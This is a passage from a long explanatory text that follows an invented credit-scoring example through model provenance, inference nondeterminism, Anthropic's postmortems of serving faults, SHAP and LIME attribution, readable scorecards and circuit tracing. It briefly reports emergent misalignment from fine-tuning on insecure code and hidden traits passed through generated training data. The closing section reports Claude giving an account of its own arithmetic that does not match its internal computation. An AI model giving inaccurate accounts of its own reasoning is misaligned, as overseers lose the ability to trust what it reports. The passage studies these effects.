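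Measured rates also depend on the questions, the model that judges the answers, and the cutoff for calling an answer misaligned. Domingues and colleagues built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. They applied it to eight open models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with almost the same overall rate could misbehave in different ways, so a lender who sees only that rate might miss the behaviour it most needs to know about. The study used only one seed for each combination of model and dataset. The cause of the effect is still disputed.

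In the insecure-code experiments, control models fine-tuned on the same prompts with harmless answers showed almost no emergent misalignment. That is reassuring for the lender, because ordinary loan decisions are probably more like the control data than like insecure code. Files from a firm that had misled its customers for years might carry more risk. The engineer would also struggle to notice a problem, because her tests cover only loan applications and her model returns a number instead of text that could sound alarming. Nobody knows whether this kind of misalignment would change a credit score.

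### Model cards, signatures and family trees

A good model card would help with some of this. It would list the model's data sources and any other models that generated training text for it, so the engineer would know where to look. But a maker can't report a trait it hasn't noticed. It might, for example, have tested the model's knowledge of finance but not what the model would do to someone who betrayed it. Nguyen and colleagues consider both model cards and AI bills of materials immature as records of security and provenance.

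Signing a model makes tampering easier to detect. The maker computes a hash of the files and signs it with a private key. The engineer recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the maker's public key. If anyone has altered even one weight after signing, the check fails. The check would catch a doctored copy of the download, unless the attacker had also stolen the private key. It would not catch anything that entered during training, such as a hidden preference for owls, because the maker would have signed the model with that preference already in it. Signatures are also useless if nobody checks them, and Nguyen and colleagues found no such check in any of their four patterns.

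Lineage records are meant to show which model came from which. Hugging Face lets people name a parent model and say whether they fine-tuned it, compressed it or merged it with another. However, Ajibode and colleagues found that more than half of the entries for license and for the method of reuse were empty. They trained classifiers to predict the missing entries from the tags on a model's page and the changes in its configuration file. People who adapt a model often remove general settings from this file and add specific ones, such as the type of problem the model should solve.

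When they applied this to 317,133 language models, the number of chains they could trace from one model to the next rose from 31,795 to 131,788. These are predictions, so some will be wrong. Even a correct chain would show only that somebody fine-tuned a model, not what data they used. The engineer could still use it to check whether her model descends from a flagged one, and whether a model that wrote some of her training data has the same base as hers, which is when subliminal learning is strongest.

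None of these records can replace information the maker withholds. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led from Stanford University, scores large AI companies on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in the 2025 edition, though part of the fall may reflect a harder test, because the researchers had revised their questions. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. IBM scored 95, which suggests that commercial developers can disclose far more than most do.

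## How the software around a model changes what it does

The engineer may never learn everything that went into the model, but she has kept the finished file, and its weights have not changed since the day the lender refused the applicant. She runs the application through the model again. On the day of the refusal the exact score was 0.54117, and today it is 0.54093. (These numbers are invented, like the rest of the loan example.)

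The difference comes from the software around the model. Weights do nothing on their own, so other programs turn the application into tokens, add any standing instructions, decide which requests to process together, send the arithmetic to the chips and convert the result into a score. Any of these programs can change the output even if the weights stay the same. Usually the change is as harmless as this one. But in 2025 and again in 2026, faults in this kind of software made Anthropic's products noticeably worse, and the company took weeks to find the causes.

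### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates this with a format that keeps three digits. Adding 1,230 and 23.4 gives 1,253.4, which this format rounds to 1,250.

Because of this rounding, the same numbers can have different sums if a computer adds them in a different order. In ordinary Python:

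(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. In the first line, the computer adds 0.1 to a number so large that the 0.1 is lost in rounding. In the second, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. The post also gives an example of eight numbers that should add up to exactly zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produces 102 different answers, all extremely close to zero.

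### How a busy server changes an answer

A graphics chip, or GPU, works most efficiently on many requests at once. The program that runs the model, called an inference engine, therefore groups the requests it has at any moment into a batch. The size of the batch can affect the order in which the GPU adds numbers.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the sum a + b + c + d to show how batch size can change the order of addition. If the batch contains one request, part of the chip would otherwise be idle, so the software splits the sum between two processors. One computes a + b, the other computes c + d, and the software combines the results. If the batch contains four requests, there is enough work for each processor to compute whole sums, adding the numbers from left to right.

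Take a = 1,000 and b = c = d = 4 (invented numbers), and round every result to three digits as before:

alone: (1,000 + 4) + (4 + 4) → 1,000 + 8 → 1,010

in a batch of four: ((1,000 + 4) + 4) + 4 → 1,000

The true sum is 1,012. Each 4 is lost to rounding if the processor adds it separately, but two 4s added together first are large enough to change the result. Real engines keep more digits, so the differences are much smaller, but a model computes a great many such sums for every token.

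Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got results identical to the last bit. A language model also normally uses no operation in which the order that the GPU's processors finish matters. The lab therefore argues that answers don't vary because processors finish, and so add numbers, in an unpredictable order, which is another explanation engineers often give. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would return exactly the same outputs, but users can't arrange that because they control only their own requests.

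Parnas wanted interfaces to hide details like batch size so that the calling code would not depend on them. Here the interface hides the batch size from the lender's code, but the code's results still depend on it.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times. It set the temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen, to 0. At that setting the engine always takes the most probable token, so all the answers should have been the same. Instead there were 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. After that, his birthplace was "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in eight.

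Thinking Machines Lab then replaced the engine's kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU. The new kernels were batch-invariant, meaning they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 answers were identical.

At temperature 0, rounding can change a token only if two candidates are almost equally probable, which is rare. But each new token depends on the earlier ones, so one changed token can alter everything after it. For *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, first one at a time and then on a busy server. In many cases the two answers matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After it, most pairs hardly matched.

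### Whether a loan decision could flip

The lender's model returns a single number, so differences can't build up as they can over a long text. A shift from 0.54117 to 0.54093 doesn't affect this applicant, because the cutoff is 0.60, but a shift of that size could affect someone who scored 0.60003.

Commercial services can vary by more than that. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines Jev, a hosted model that returns a decision with a probability. In five identical passes over one set of marking decisions, about 3% of the decisions changed at least once. All of these were borderline cases, where the average probability was within 0.1 of the 0.5 cutoff. A language model called Luna was less consistent in a small spot check, giving the same decision twice in 71 of 82 cases.

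*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports more consistent decisions. In its experiment, five hosted decision models each received the same 50 questions twice. Four made the same choice both times on every question, and the fifth did so on 96% of them. The probabilities were less consistent, and one changed by 0.111 between two identical requests.

The applicant was only 0.06 below the cutoff, so if the lender had rented a model like these, sending her application several times would have been worthwhile. A lender that runs its own copy should see much smaller shifts if only the batch changes.

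Paid services do not always let users set the temperature to 0. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports a test in which 14 commercial deployments received 70 prompts about blood glucose meters, five times on each of two days. The deployments did not reproduce their assessments. Eight of them rejected temperature 0, and four run by Google accepted the setting but, according to Google's documentation, ignore it. The remaining model, Claude Haiku 4.5, ran at temperature 0 and still changed its label on four of the prompts.

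### What repeatable answers cost

Adding numbers in a fixed order gives up some of the speed of flexible kernels. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds on the normal engine, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix, and 42 seconds with an improved version, about 61.5% longer than on the normal engine. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34.35% for a similar mode in SGLang, a widely used inference engine. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

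One request that needs a repeatable answer can also slow down the other requests in its batch. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second with 11 requests on SGLang. When one of the 11 needed repeatable output, the engine put the whole batch through slower kernels and the speed fell to about 415. Their alternative generates all tokens at full speed. For requests that need repeatable output, it then recomputes the tokens in a fixed order and replaces any that differ. Zhao and colleagues keep most of the fast kernels and pad batches to a fixed size while the model generates text. They report 15% to 324% more output than with batch-invariant kernels. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that its system adds about 1.8% delay. These measurements use different models, chips and baselines, so they don't show which method slows generation least, but the slowdown seems to be shrinking.

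The available repeatable modes do not always work, either. *Batch Invariance*, a documentation page for vLLM, another popular engine, describes the feature as a beta version that users have to switch on. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang. They varied the batch size and less obvious factors, such as whether the engine processed a long prompt in one piece or several, and whether it reused stored work from an earlier request with the same opening words.

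With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, all four set-ups that Qin and colleagues tested failed some comparisons of every kind, and in vLLM's mode none of the 90 comparisons of split prompts matched. Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of tested models. Qin and colleagues then built their own engine, which passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They point out that a mismatch is not necessarily a bug, and that an engine can be wrong even if its results are perfectly repeatable.

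Repeatability also depends on the equipment. Zhao and colleagues promise identical outputs only when the hardware, software and number format are the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and reports that a model's accuracy varied among them even when the engine always took the most probable token. It recommends 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits than the 16-bit numbers engines commonly use. So if the lender replaced its GPU in May, a rerun in June might not reproduce the score from April.

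### The same model from different providers

Rounding is only one reason two companies that serve the same weights can return different answers. *DiFR* (2025) reports a test of five public services that all offered Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers sent each service the same 2,000 prompts at temperature 0 and measured how far its answers departed from those of a reference copy of the model. The size of the departure varied substantially between services.

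Two of the services, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older chat template with an older system prompt. A chat template is the fixed text that software wraps around a user's message before passing it to the model, and a system prompt is a standing instruction at the start. The researchers thought the older template and prompt accounted for much of the difference at the two services. Neither is part of the model's weights, and a customer may not see either.

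A provider may also store the weights with fewer digits to save memory. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people compare the answers of different models. Its operators warn that some providers may serve such reduced versions without clearly disclosing it. They also say they cannot verify whether an answer from a company's closed model comes from the model alone or also from other processing around it. The engineer would have the same problem if the lender had rented its model. If the provider changed the text around her requests but kept the model's name and weights, her scores could change and she would have no way to see why.

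### The compiler fault at Anthropic

In early August 2025, some users began complaining that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the software that serves the models, of which the hardest to find involved a compiler.

At each step, Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software keeps the most likely tokens and picks one at random, weighted by probability. Claude models are too large for one chip, so this work runs across many chips, including Google's TPUs. A compiler called XLA turns Anthropic's program into instructions for the TPUs.

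Claude calculates these probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the part of the TPU that processes them is built for 32-bit numbers. By default, XLA can do some of the steps in 32 bits to save time. Two steps that should have agreed on the most probable token could then disagree. In a simplified example with invented numbers, one step calculates the highest probability as 0.4013. Another step uses rounded values, in which the same token has 0.401, and looks for tokens with a probability of at least 0.4013. It finds none, so it excludes the most probable token.

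In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature 0, and added a workaround. By August 2025, its engineers had traced the problem to the mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit steps. Late that month, they released rewritten code for choosing tokens and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause.

But removing the workaround exposed a second fault that it had been masking. To find the most probable tokens quickly, the software used a method called approximate top-k, which was supposed to risk mistakes only among the least probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it sometimes returned completely wrong results.

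The second fault behaved differently depending on which operations ran before or after it. A prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Switching on debugging tools could also change the fault, whereas the lender's engineer can step through the date library with a debugger without affecting the misread date. Reading Anthropic's own code would not have been enough either, because the error was in the compiler. Anthropic's engineers eventually wrote a small program that reproduced the fault on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors, and they shared it with the team that develops XLA for TPUs.

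While investigating, Anthropic's engineers also found that the exact method was no longer too slow to use. They switched to it and moved some other steps to 32-bit precision. Anthropic confirmed that the fault had affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and judged from user reports that it had probably affected Opus 3. The engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

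The other two faults were simpler. One was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the error far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected repeatedly because follow-up messages tended to return to the same server.

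A misconfiguration on 25 August caused a third fault, which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A few people who asked questions in English got answers with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle.

Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. It says its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. It also admits relying too much on noisy evaluations.

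A rough calculation shows how noise could hide the first weeks of the routing error. Suppose a benchmark draws 500 new questions each time and the model normally answers 80% of them correctly. Chance alone will typically move the score by about

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

If 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong servers and half of those answers are wrong as a result (the half is an invented figure), the score falls by at most 0.4 points, and nobody would notice. If 16% go to the wrong servers, the score could fall by as much as 8 points, but a test would show this only if it ran at the right time and its questions were routed the same way as users' requests. One of Anthropic's remedies was to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

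The three faults also overlapped, and each caused different symptoms at different rates on different kinds of hardware, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Privacy rules limited when engineers could read users' conversations, which made it harder to find examples of the faults. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with a routine change to its servers.

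### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026 users complained again, this time mainly about Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, three changes to the software around the model caused the problems, and customers who called the models directly were unaffected.

In the first change, on 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default setting for how much a model reasons before it answers from high to medium. At the high setting, some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium was much faster and only slightly less capable. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on the default, and on 7 April the company changed the default back. This resembles the changed defaults in scikit-learn, except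 that Anthropic had announced the change to users in the product itself.

The second change came on 26 March and involved a cache, a store of earlier work that makes repeated requests cheaper. Claude Code normally sends the model its own earlier reasoning along with each new message, so that it has a record of why it made each edit. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the new code was supposed to delete the older reasoning once. Because of a bug, it did so again on every later turn. The model kept working with less and less of this record, and users saw it become forgetful, repeat itself and make odd choices of tools. The deletions also made the cache less effective, which Anthropic thinks is why some people used up their allowances faster than expected.

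This bug got past several human and automated code reviews, as well as automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it further. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

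Anthropic later reran its automated reviewer on the faulty change. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant repositories, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging for automated review, but it is a single case, and whoever chose the repositories already knew where the bug was.

The third change, on 16 April, added an instruction to the system prompt to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. Anthropic limited the model to 25 words between tool uses and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. During the investigation, engineers used a wider set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

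A 3% drop on one evaluation is modest evidence, and Anthropic says the instruction caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. The case for removing it was still strong, since a company loses little by deleting a suspect line.

### Changing anything changes everything

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) draws on experience at Google to describe a problem it calls entanglement. A model combines all its inputs, so if one input starts to behave differently, the best way to use the others may change too. The paper names this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and applies it to settings, thresholds and the choice of data as well as inputs. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar and Garcia, 2024) illustrates the principle with a default value that someone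 changes from 0 to −1. To a programmer both may simply mean "unknown", but a model can treat them as different amounts.

The lender could run into this by fixing the duplicate rule. Suppose it had used the same function to prepare the 8,000 loan files for fine-tuning. The function might have deleted some payments to a cleaner who earned 2,000 a month, so that her file showed an income of 1,800. The model would then have learned to treat a recorded income of 1,800 as normal for a cleaner who repays her loans.

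Now the engineer corrects the function. New applicants appear with their full 2,000, and the model scores them as if they were better off than the cleaners in the old files. Their scores may be too high, and the lender may need to move its 0.60 cutoff. Sculley and colleagues describe the same problem, in which a model adapts to a consistently wrong input and a silent correction disrupts its results. The engineer should still fix the rule, but she also needs to fine-tune the model again on corrected files and choose the cutoff again.

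Other parts of the firm may depend on the score without her knowledge. If the marketing department copies it from a log to decide who gets a credit card offer, her fix will change those offers too. Sculley and colleagues call such users undeclared consumers. They also estimate that at least 95% of the code in a mature system may be "glue code" that moves data in and out of the machine-learning code, so there are many places where a harmless-looking change could alter what the system does.

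The principle describes Anthropic's difficulty well, because its engineers could not tell beforehand which changes were safe. They removed a workaround that looked unnecessary and exposed a fault in the compiler. Taken literally, though, the principle is an exaggeration. Engineers can change the colour of a button without altering any model's output, and Anthropic presumably made many other harmless changes in August 2025. Sculley and colleagues were also thinking mostly of models that learn from changing data, while Claude's weights stayed the same throughout both incidents.

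### How Anthropic found the causes

Anthropic traced almost all of these problems to specific changes, often to the day, but nobody can yet do anything comparable for a model's weights.

User complaints prompted both investigations, and some of the complaints included examples that engineers could reproduce. Anthropic had records of what it had changed and when, so it could compare complaints with releases. It could undo a suspect change and see whether the problem went away. It could also test parts separately, as it did when it reproduced the compiler fault in a small program and deleted single lines from the system prompt. Its staff had access to every layer involved except the compiler, and the compiler's developers were willing to help.

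A customer could have done very little of this. Someone who noticed worse answers in August 2025 could not see which server had handled the request or what Anthropic had released that week. Both accounts also come from the company responsible. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

The explanations also don't cover what happened inside the model. Anthropic can say when it added the instruction about word counts and that scores on one evaluation were lower with it, but it does not explain how a limit on words led the models to make worse decisions about code.

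### What the lender needs to save

All of these methods depend on reproducing what happened. An engineer who can't reproduce a refusal can't test whether a particular factor caused it, because she won't know whether a different score came from her change or from something else. For every application, the lender would have to save more than the applicant's form.

| What to save | What it could reveal |
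|---|---|
| The exact text that reached the model, including templates and instructions | A changed prompt or an old chat template |
| Hashes of the model file and its configuration | A different or altered model |
| Versions of the libraries, inference engine and compiler | A changed default or a fault like the one in approximate top-k |
| The server, type of chip and number format | A routing error or a difference in hardware |
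| Temperature, random seed and other settings | Chance in the choice of tokens |
| The score with all its digits | A small shift that rounding to 0.54 would hide |

The batch is harder to save, because it contains other people's applications. If the engineer switches on a repeatable mode only when she investigates, she might reproduce the wrong number. Suppose an applicant scored 0.59998 in a busy batch and was refused. In repeatable mode, the same application might score 0.60003 every time and be approved. The lender therefore needs to use the repeatable mode from the start, or process applications one at a time. Large providers avoid this because of the cost, but a small lender with a few hundred applications a day would hardly notice the delay.

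For the original applicant, the engineer can rule out rounding. She reruns the application alone and in batches of various sizes, and every score falls between 0.540 and 0.542. She then restores only the payment that the duplicate rule had deleted, and the score rises to 0.57. She can attribute the extra 0.03 to that payment, but the applicant is still below the cutoff.

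## Methods for explaining a model, and how far they reach

With the missing payment restored, the applicant scores 0.57, and the engineer still can't say why the model did not give her 0.60. She has four ways to look for an answer. She can change the inputs and watch the score, replace the model with one that people can read, examine the numbers inside it, or read reasoning that a model writes out in words. (All figures about the lender and its applicants are still invented.)

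### Dividing a score among its causes

An attribution method gives each feature of an input a share of the credit or blame for the output. A feature here is an item in the application, such as overdraft fees, rather than a pattern inside the model. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known method, which is based on Shapley values from game theory. Shapley values divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together.

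Suppose a simple model deducts points from a score for two problems, overdraft fees and late rent. It deducts nothing for neither, 0.1 for overdraft fees alone, 0.2 for late rent alone, and 0.6 for both. The separate deductions add up to only 0.3, so any explanation has to split the other 0.3 between the two problems. The Shapley rule adds the features (here, the two problems) one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one increases the deduction.

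| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B first, then A | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Overdraft fees therefore get 0.25 and late rent gets 0.35, which add up to 0.6. For any number of features, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of features, v(S) is the output when only the features in group S are present, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out feature i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly that group comes before i. For overdraft fees, the sum is ½ × (0.1 − 0) + ½ × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.25.

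Lundberg and Lee proved that only one explanation of this additive kind has a certain set of desirable properties. According to *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019), one of these is that the shares always add up to the gap between this prediction and the average prediction. If the lender's average applicant scores 0.66, the gap is −0.09, and SHAP might assign −0.06 to overdraft fees, −0.05 to irregular income and +0.02 to rent paid on time.

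The engineer can get these numbers without seeing the weights, but she needs the application, a sample of other applications and the ability to run the model many times. The model can't score an application with the income missing, so "leaving out" a feature usually means filling it in from other people's applications. This can create combinations that no real person has, such as a cleaner's payments with an office worker's tax code.

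The number of groups is another problem. With 20 features there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 groups, which would take about twelve days to run at one second each. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing Shapley values exactly is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as features are added. The general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, therefore samples some of the groups. It also assumes that the features are independent, which is clearly untrue of income and overdraft fees.

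A popular alternative, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of one application, scores them with the model, and fits a linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. LIME can work well if the model is nearly linear around this applicant, and badly if the model curves sharply near her.

### Different methods give different reasons

If the engineer runs both SHAP and LIME, she may get two different lists of reasons. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares them on credit-risk data. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important features but ranked them differently. LIME ranked home ownership first, and SHAP ranked it eleventh. Combining the methods was expected to make the explanation more reliable, but the paper concludes that averaging two conflicting rankings produces a third that neither method supports. It also found that importance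 was spread over many features, so a short list of "main reasons" would leave out a lot.

*XALIGN* (2026) reports similarly mixed results on a standard set of German credit data. KernelSHAP, LIME and TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models made of decision trees, gave similar patterns for the loan's length and size and the state of the applicant's checking account. For some values of other features, their estimates of the effect differed in size or even in direction.

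Small decisions about data can also change explanations. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers kept a classifier fixed and replaced exact ages with age bands. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. But for 45% to 94% of people, depending on the set-up, SHAP attributions changed greatly while the predicted class stayed the same. LIME's attributions for age often changed no more than they did when the researchers reran LIME, though this was partly because LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs.

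The study shows that using age bands amounts to applying SHAP to a slightly different person and a slightly different comparison group, so SHAP was not exactly wrong in that experiment. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains more generally that methods often disagree because they compute different quantities. It cites a comparison of six methods in which the typical rank correlation between methods that people treat as interchangeable was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It also cites a proof that no attribution method can have every property people intuitively want. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't show that a method is broken, but a lender could still choose whichever method gave the reasons it found least embarrassing.

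The engineer can confirm that SHAP's shares add up, repeat the calculation to see how much the results vary, and compare them with results from a different sample of applicants. She can't determine from these checks which sample this applicant should be compared with.

She also has to be careful about what a share means. In the two-problem example, late rent gets a share of 0.35, but someone with both problems who started paying rent on time would gain 0.5, because only the 0.1 for overdraft fees would remain. A person who wants to know what to do next needs a different calculation.

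### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the application that would have led to a different decision, ideally the smallest such change. If f(x) is the score for application x, and d(x, x′) measures how different two applications are, the engineer looks for the application x′ with the smallest d(x, x′) for which

f(x′) ≥ 0.60.

Again, she can do this without opening the model. She could start with the features that, according to SHAP, lowered the score most, then change them one at a time and rerun the application. Suppose she removes the overdraft fees from the last three months, and the score rises to 0.62. If she restores the fees and reduces the loan from 5,000 to 4,000, it rises to 0.61, so either change would be enough.

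These results are easy to check because each one is a claim about what the model does with a particular input, and anyone with the same model can run that input again. This is an advantage over attribution, where two people can follow the instructions correctly and get different reasons for the same output.

But the engineer has to choose which counterfactual to report. The formula selects the smallest change, and there is no natural way to compare three months without overdraft fees with borrowing 1,000 less. A poorly chosen measure of distance could also produce a suggestion the applicant can't follow, such as becoming five years older. Other suggestions might be possible to follow but misleading. If she avoided overdraft fees by using a credit card, the new debt could lower her score again.

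Editing a document is harder than editing a number in a table. When the engineer deletes the fees from a bank statement, the running balance no longer adds up, and the model might be responding to the mismatch. She should recalculate every later balance before she trusts the 0.62.

The result also applies only to the current model. If the lender fine-tunes again before the applicant reapplies, or had used a different random seed, the same change might take her only to 0.59. The engineer can tell the applicant what would have happened, but shouldn't present it as a promise about her next application.

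### Using a model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders and others who make high-stakes decisions should avoid this problem altogether. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that attempts to explain black boxes are likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause serious harm. She wants people to design models that are interpretable from the start. (A journal published the paper in 2019.)

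She objects partly because a simple explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of applicants misdescribes the decision for the other 10%. If it agreed with the model for everyone, the lender could use the explanation to make decisions and discard the model.

One kind of readable model is a scorecard. Suppose the lender's scorecard starts everyone at 80 points, adds 30 for a year of rent paid on time, and takes off 15 for each recent month with an overdraft fee. The lender approves applicants with at least 100 points. With rent paid on time and one month of overdraft fees, the applicant would get

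80 + 30 − 15 = 95.

The engineer could give her this sum as the explanation. The sum is the whole calculation, so interpreting it requires no second method, and an auditor could check whether 15 points is a reasonable penalty.

The usual objection to readable models is that they make more mistakes. Lundberg and Lee say they introduced SHAP because the most accurate models on large modern datasets are often complex ones that even experts struggle to interpret. In a high-stakes decision, an inaccurate model also does harm. If the scorecard refuses fifty people who would have repaid, knowing the exact reason may be little comfort to them.

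Rudin doubts that lenders usually have to make this trade. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, argues that it is unclear whether a high-stakes decision ever needs a black box, and that most people never try to build an interpretable model. It contrasts such decisions with handwriting recognition and online advertising, where the field developed and a single mistake does little harm. One of its warnings is about the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced an official air-quality index with another company's proprietary black-box model.

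The many equally accurate models that D'Amour and colleagues trained don't support her, because all of them were large networks and so don't show that a readable one exists. How well a readable model does also depends heavily on the type of data. A scorecard can do well when the inputs are already meaningful quantities like income and debt, but it has no obvious way to use the wording of a raw bank statement. Large networks have a big advantage on tasks like that.

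The lender could settle the question for its own loans by building a good scorecard and testing both models on 1,000 old files that neither has seen. Suppose the large model gets 900 right and the scorecard 885. They differ on 95 of those files, with the large model right on 55 and the scorecard right on 40. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about √95 ≈ 10, so a gap of 15 is weak evidence that the large model is better. (The lender also doesn't know whether people it refused in the past would have repaid, which limits any test on old files.)

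A compromise that seems well suited to this lender is to use a language model only to find facts in the statement, such as monthly income, and to make the decision with a scorecard. The language model would still be opaque, but the applicant could compare the income it found with her own records, which she can't do with a score of 0.57.

A model built to be readable can also grow too complex to follow, as a scorecard with 400 interacting rules would be for most people. Even a short scorecard doesn't show why a penalty is 15 points instead of 10. Rudin's argument is strongest when the lender has a few meaningful inputs and keeps the model small. In that case, I would want to see a real test before accepting that the black box's advantages outweigh its drawbacks.

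### Finding features inside a model

The lender already has its large model, though, and some researchers try to explain such models by reading their internal numbers. Single units are a poor place to start, because one unit can respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to untangle them. It takes x, the list of numbers that a layer holds at one moment, and turns it into a much longer list z, in which almost every entry is zero. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard equations:

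z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (the sum of the entries of z)

The first line finds the features, and the second uses them to rebuild the original numbers. Training lowers the average loss over many inputs. The first term of the loss penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature and give it a label, such as "overdraft fees".

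The earlier example of three features in two units shows how this can go wrong. Late rent was (1, 0) and gambling was (−0.5, 0.87), so a statement with both gave (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder that has found the two directions can rebuild this exactly with two features at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If it also has a spare feature pointing along (0.5, 0.87), it can use that feature alone, for a penalty of λ. Training may therefore favour a combined "late rent and gambling" feature, even though the network stored the two separately.

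### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A list of features doesn't show how a model uses them. Circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed at Anthropic, tries to connect them in five steps:

1. Researchers train a "transcoder" to imitate the parts of the model that process each token separately. Like an autoencoder, it uses features that are mostly inactive.
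2. They run one prompt and add correction terms wherever the imitation differs from the original. They copy the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens.
3. They draw a graph of how strongly each active feature influences the others and the answer, then remove the less important parts.
4. They label the remaining features and group similar ones.
5. They suppress or replace features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

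Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin when the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

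Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, at roughly 92. The other handled only the last digits, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which led to an answer ending in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school but not the one the graph showed. The researchers suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition through separate processes, with the explanations imitating those in its training data.

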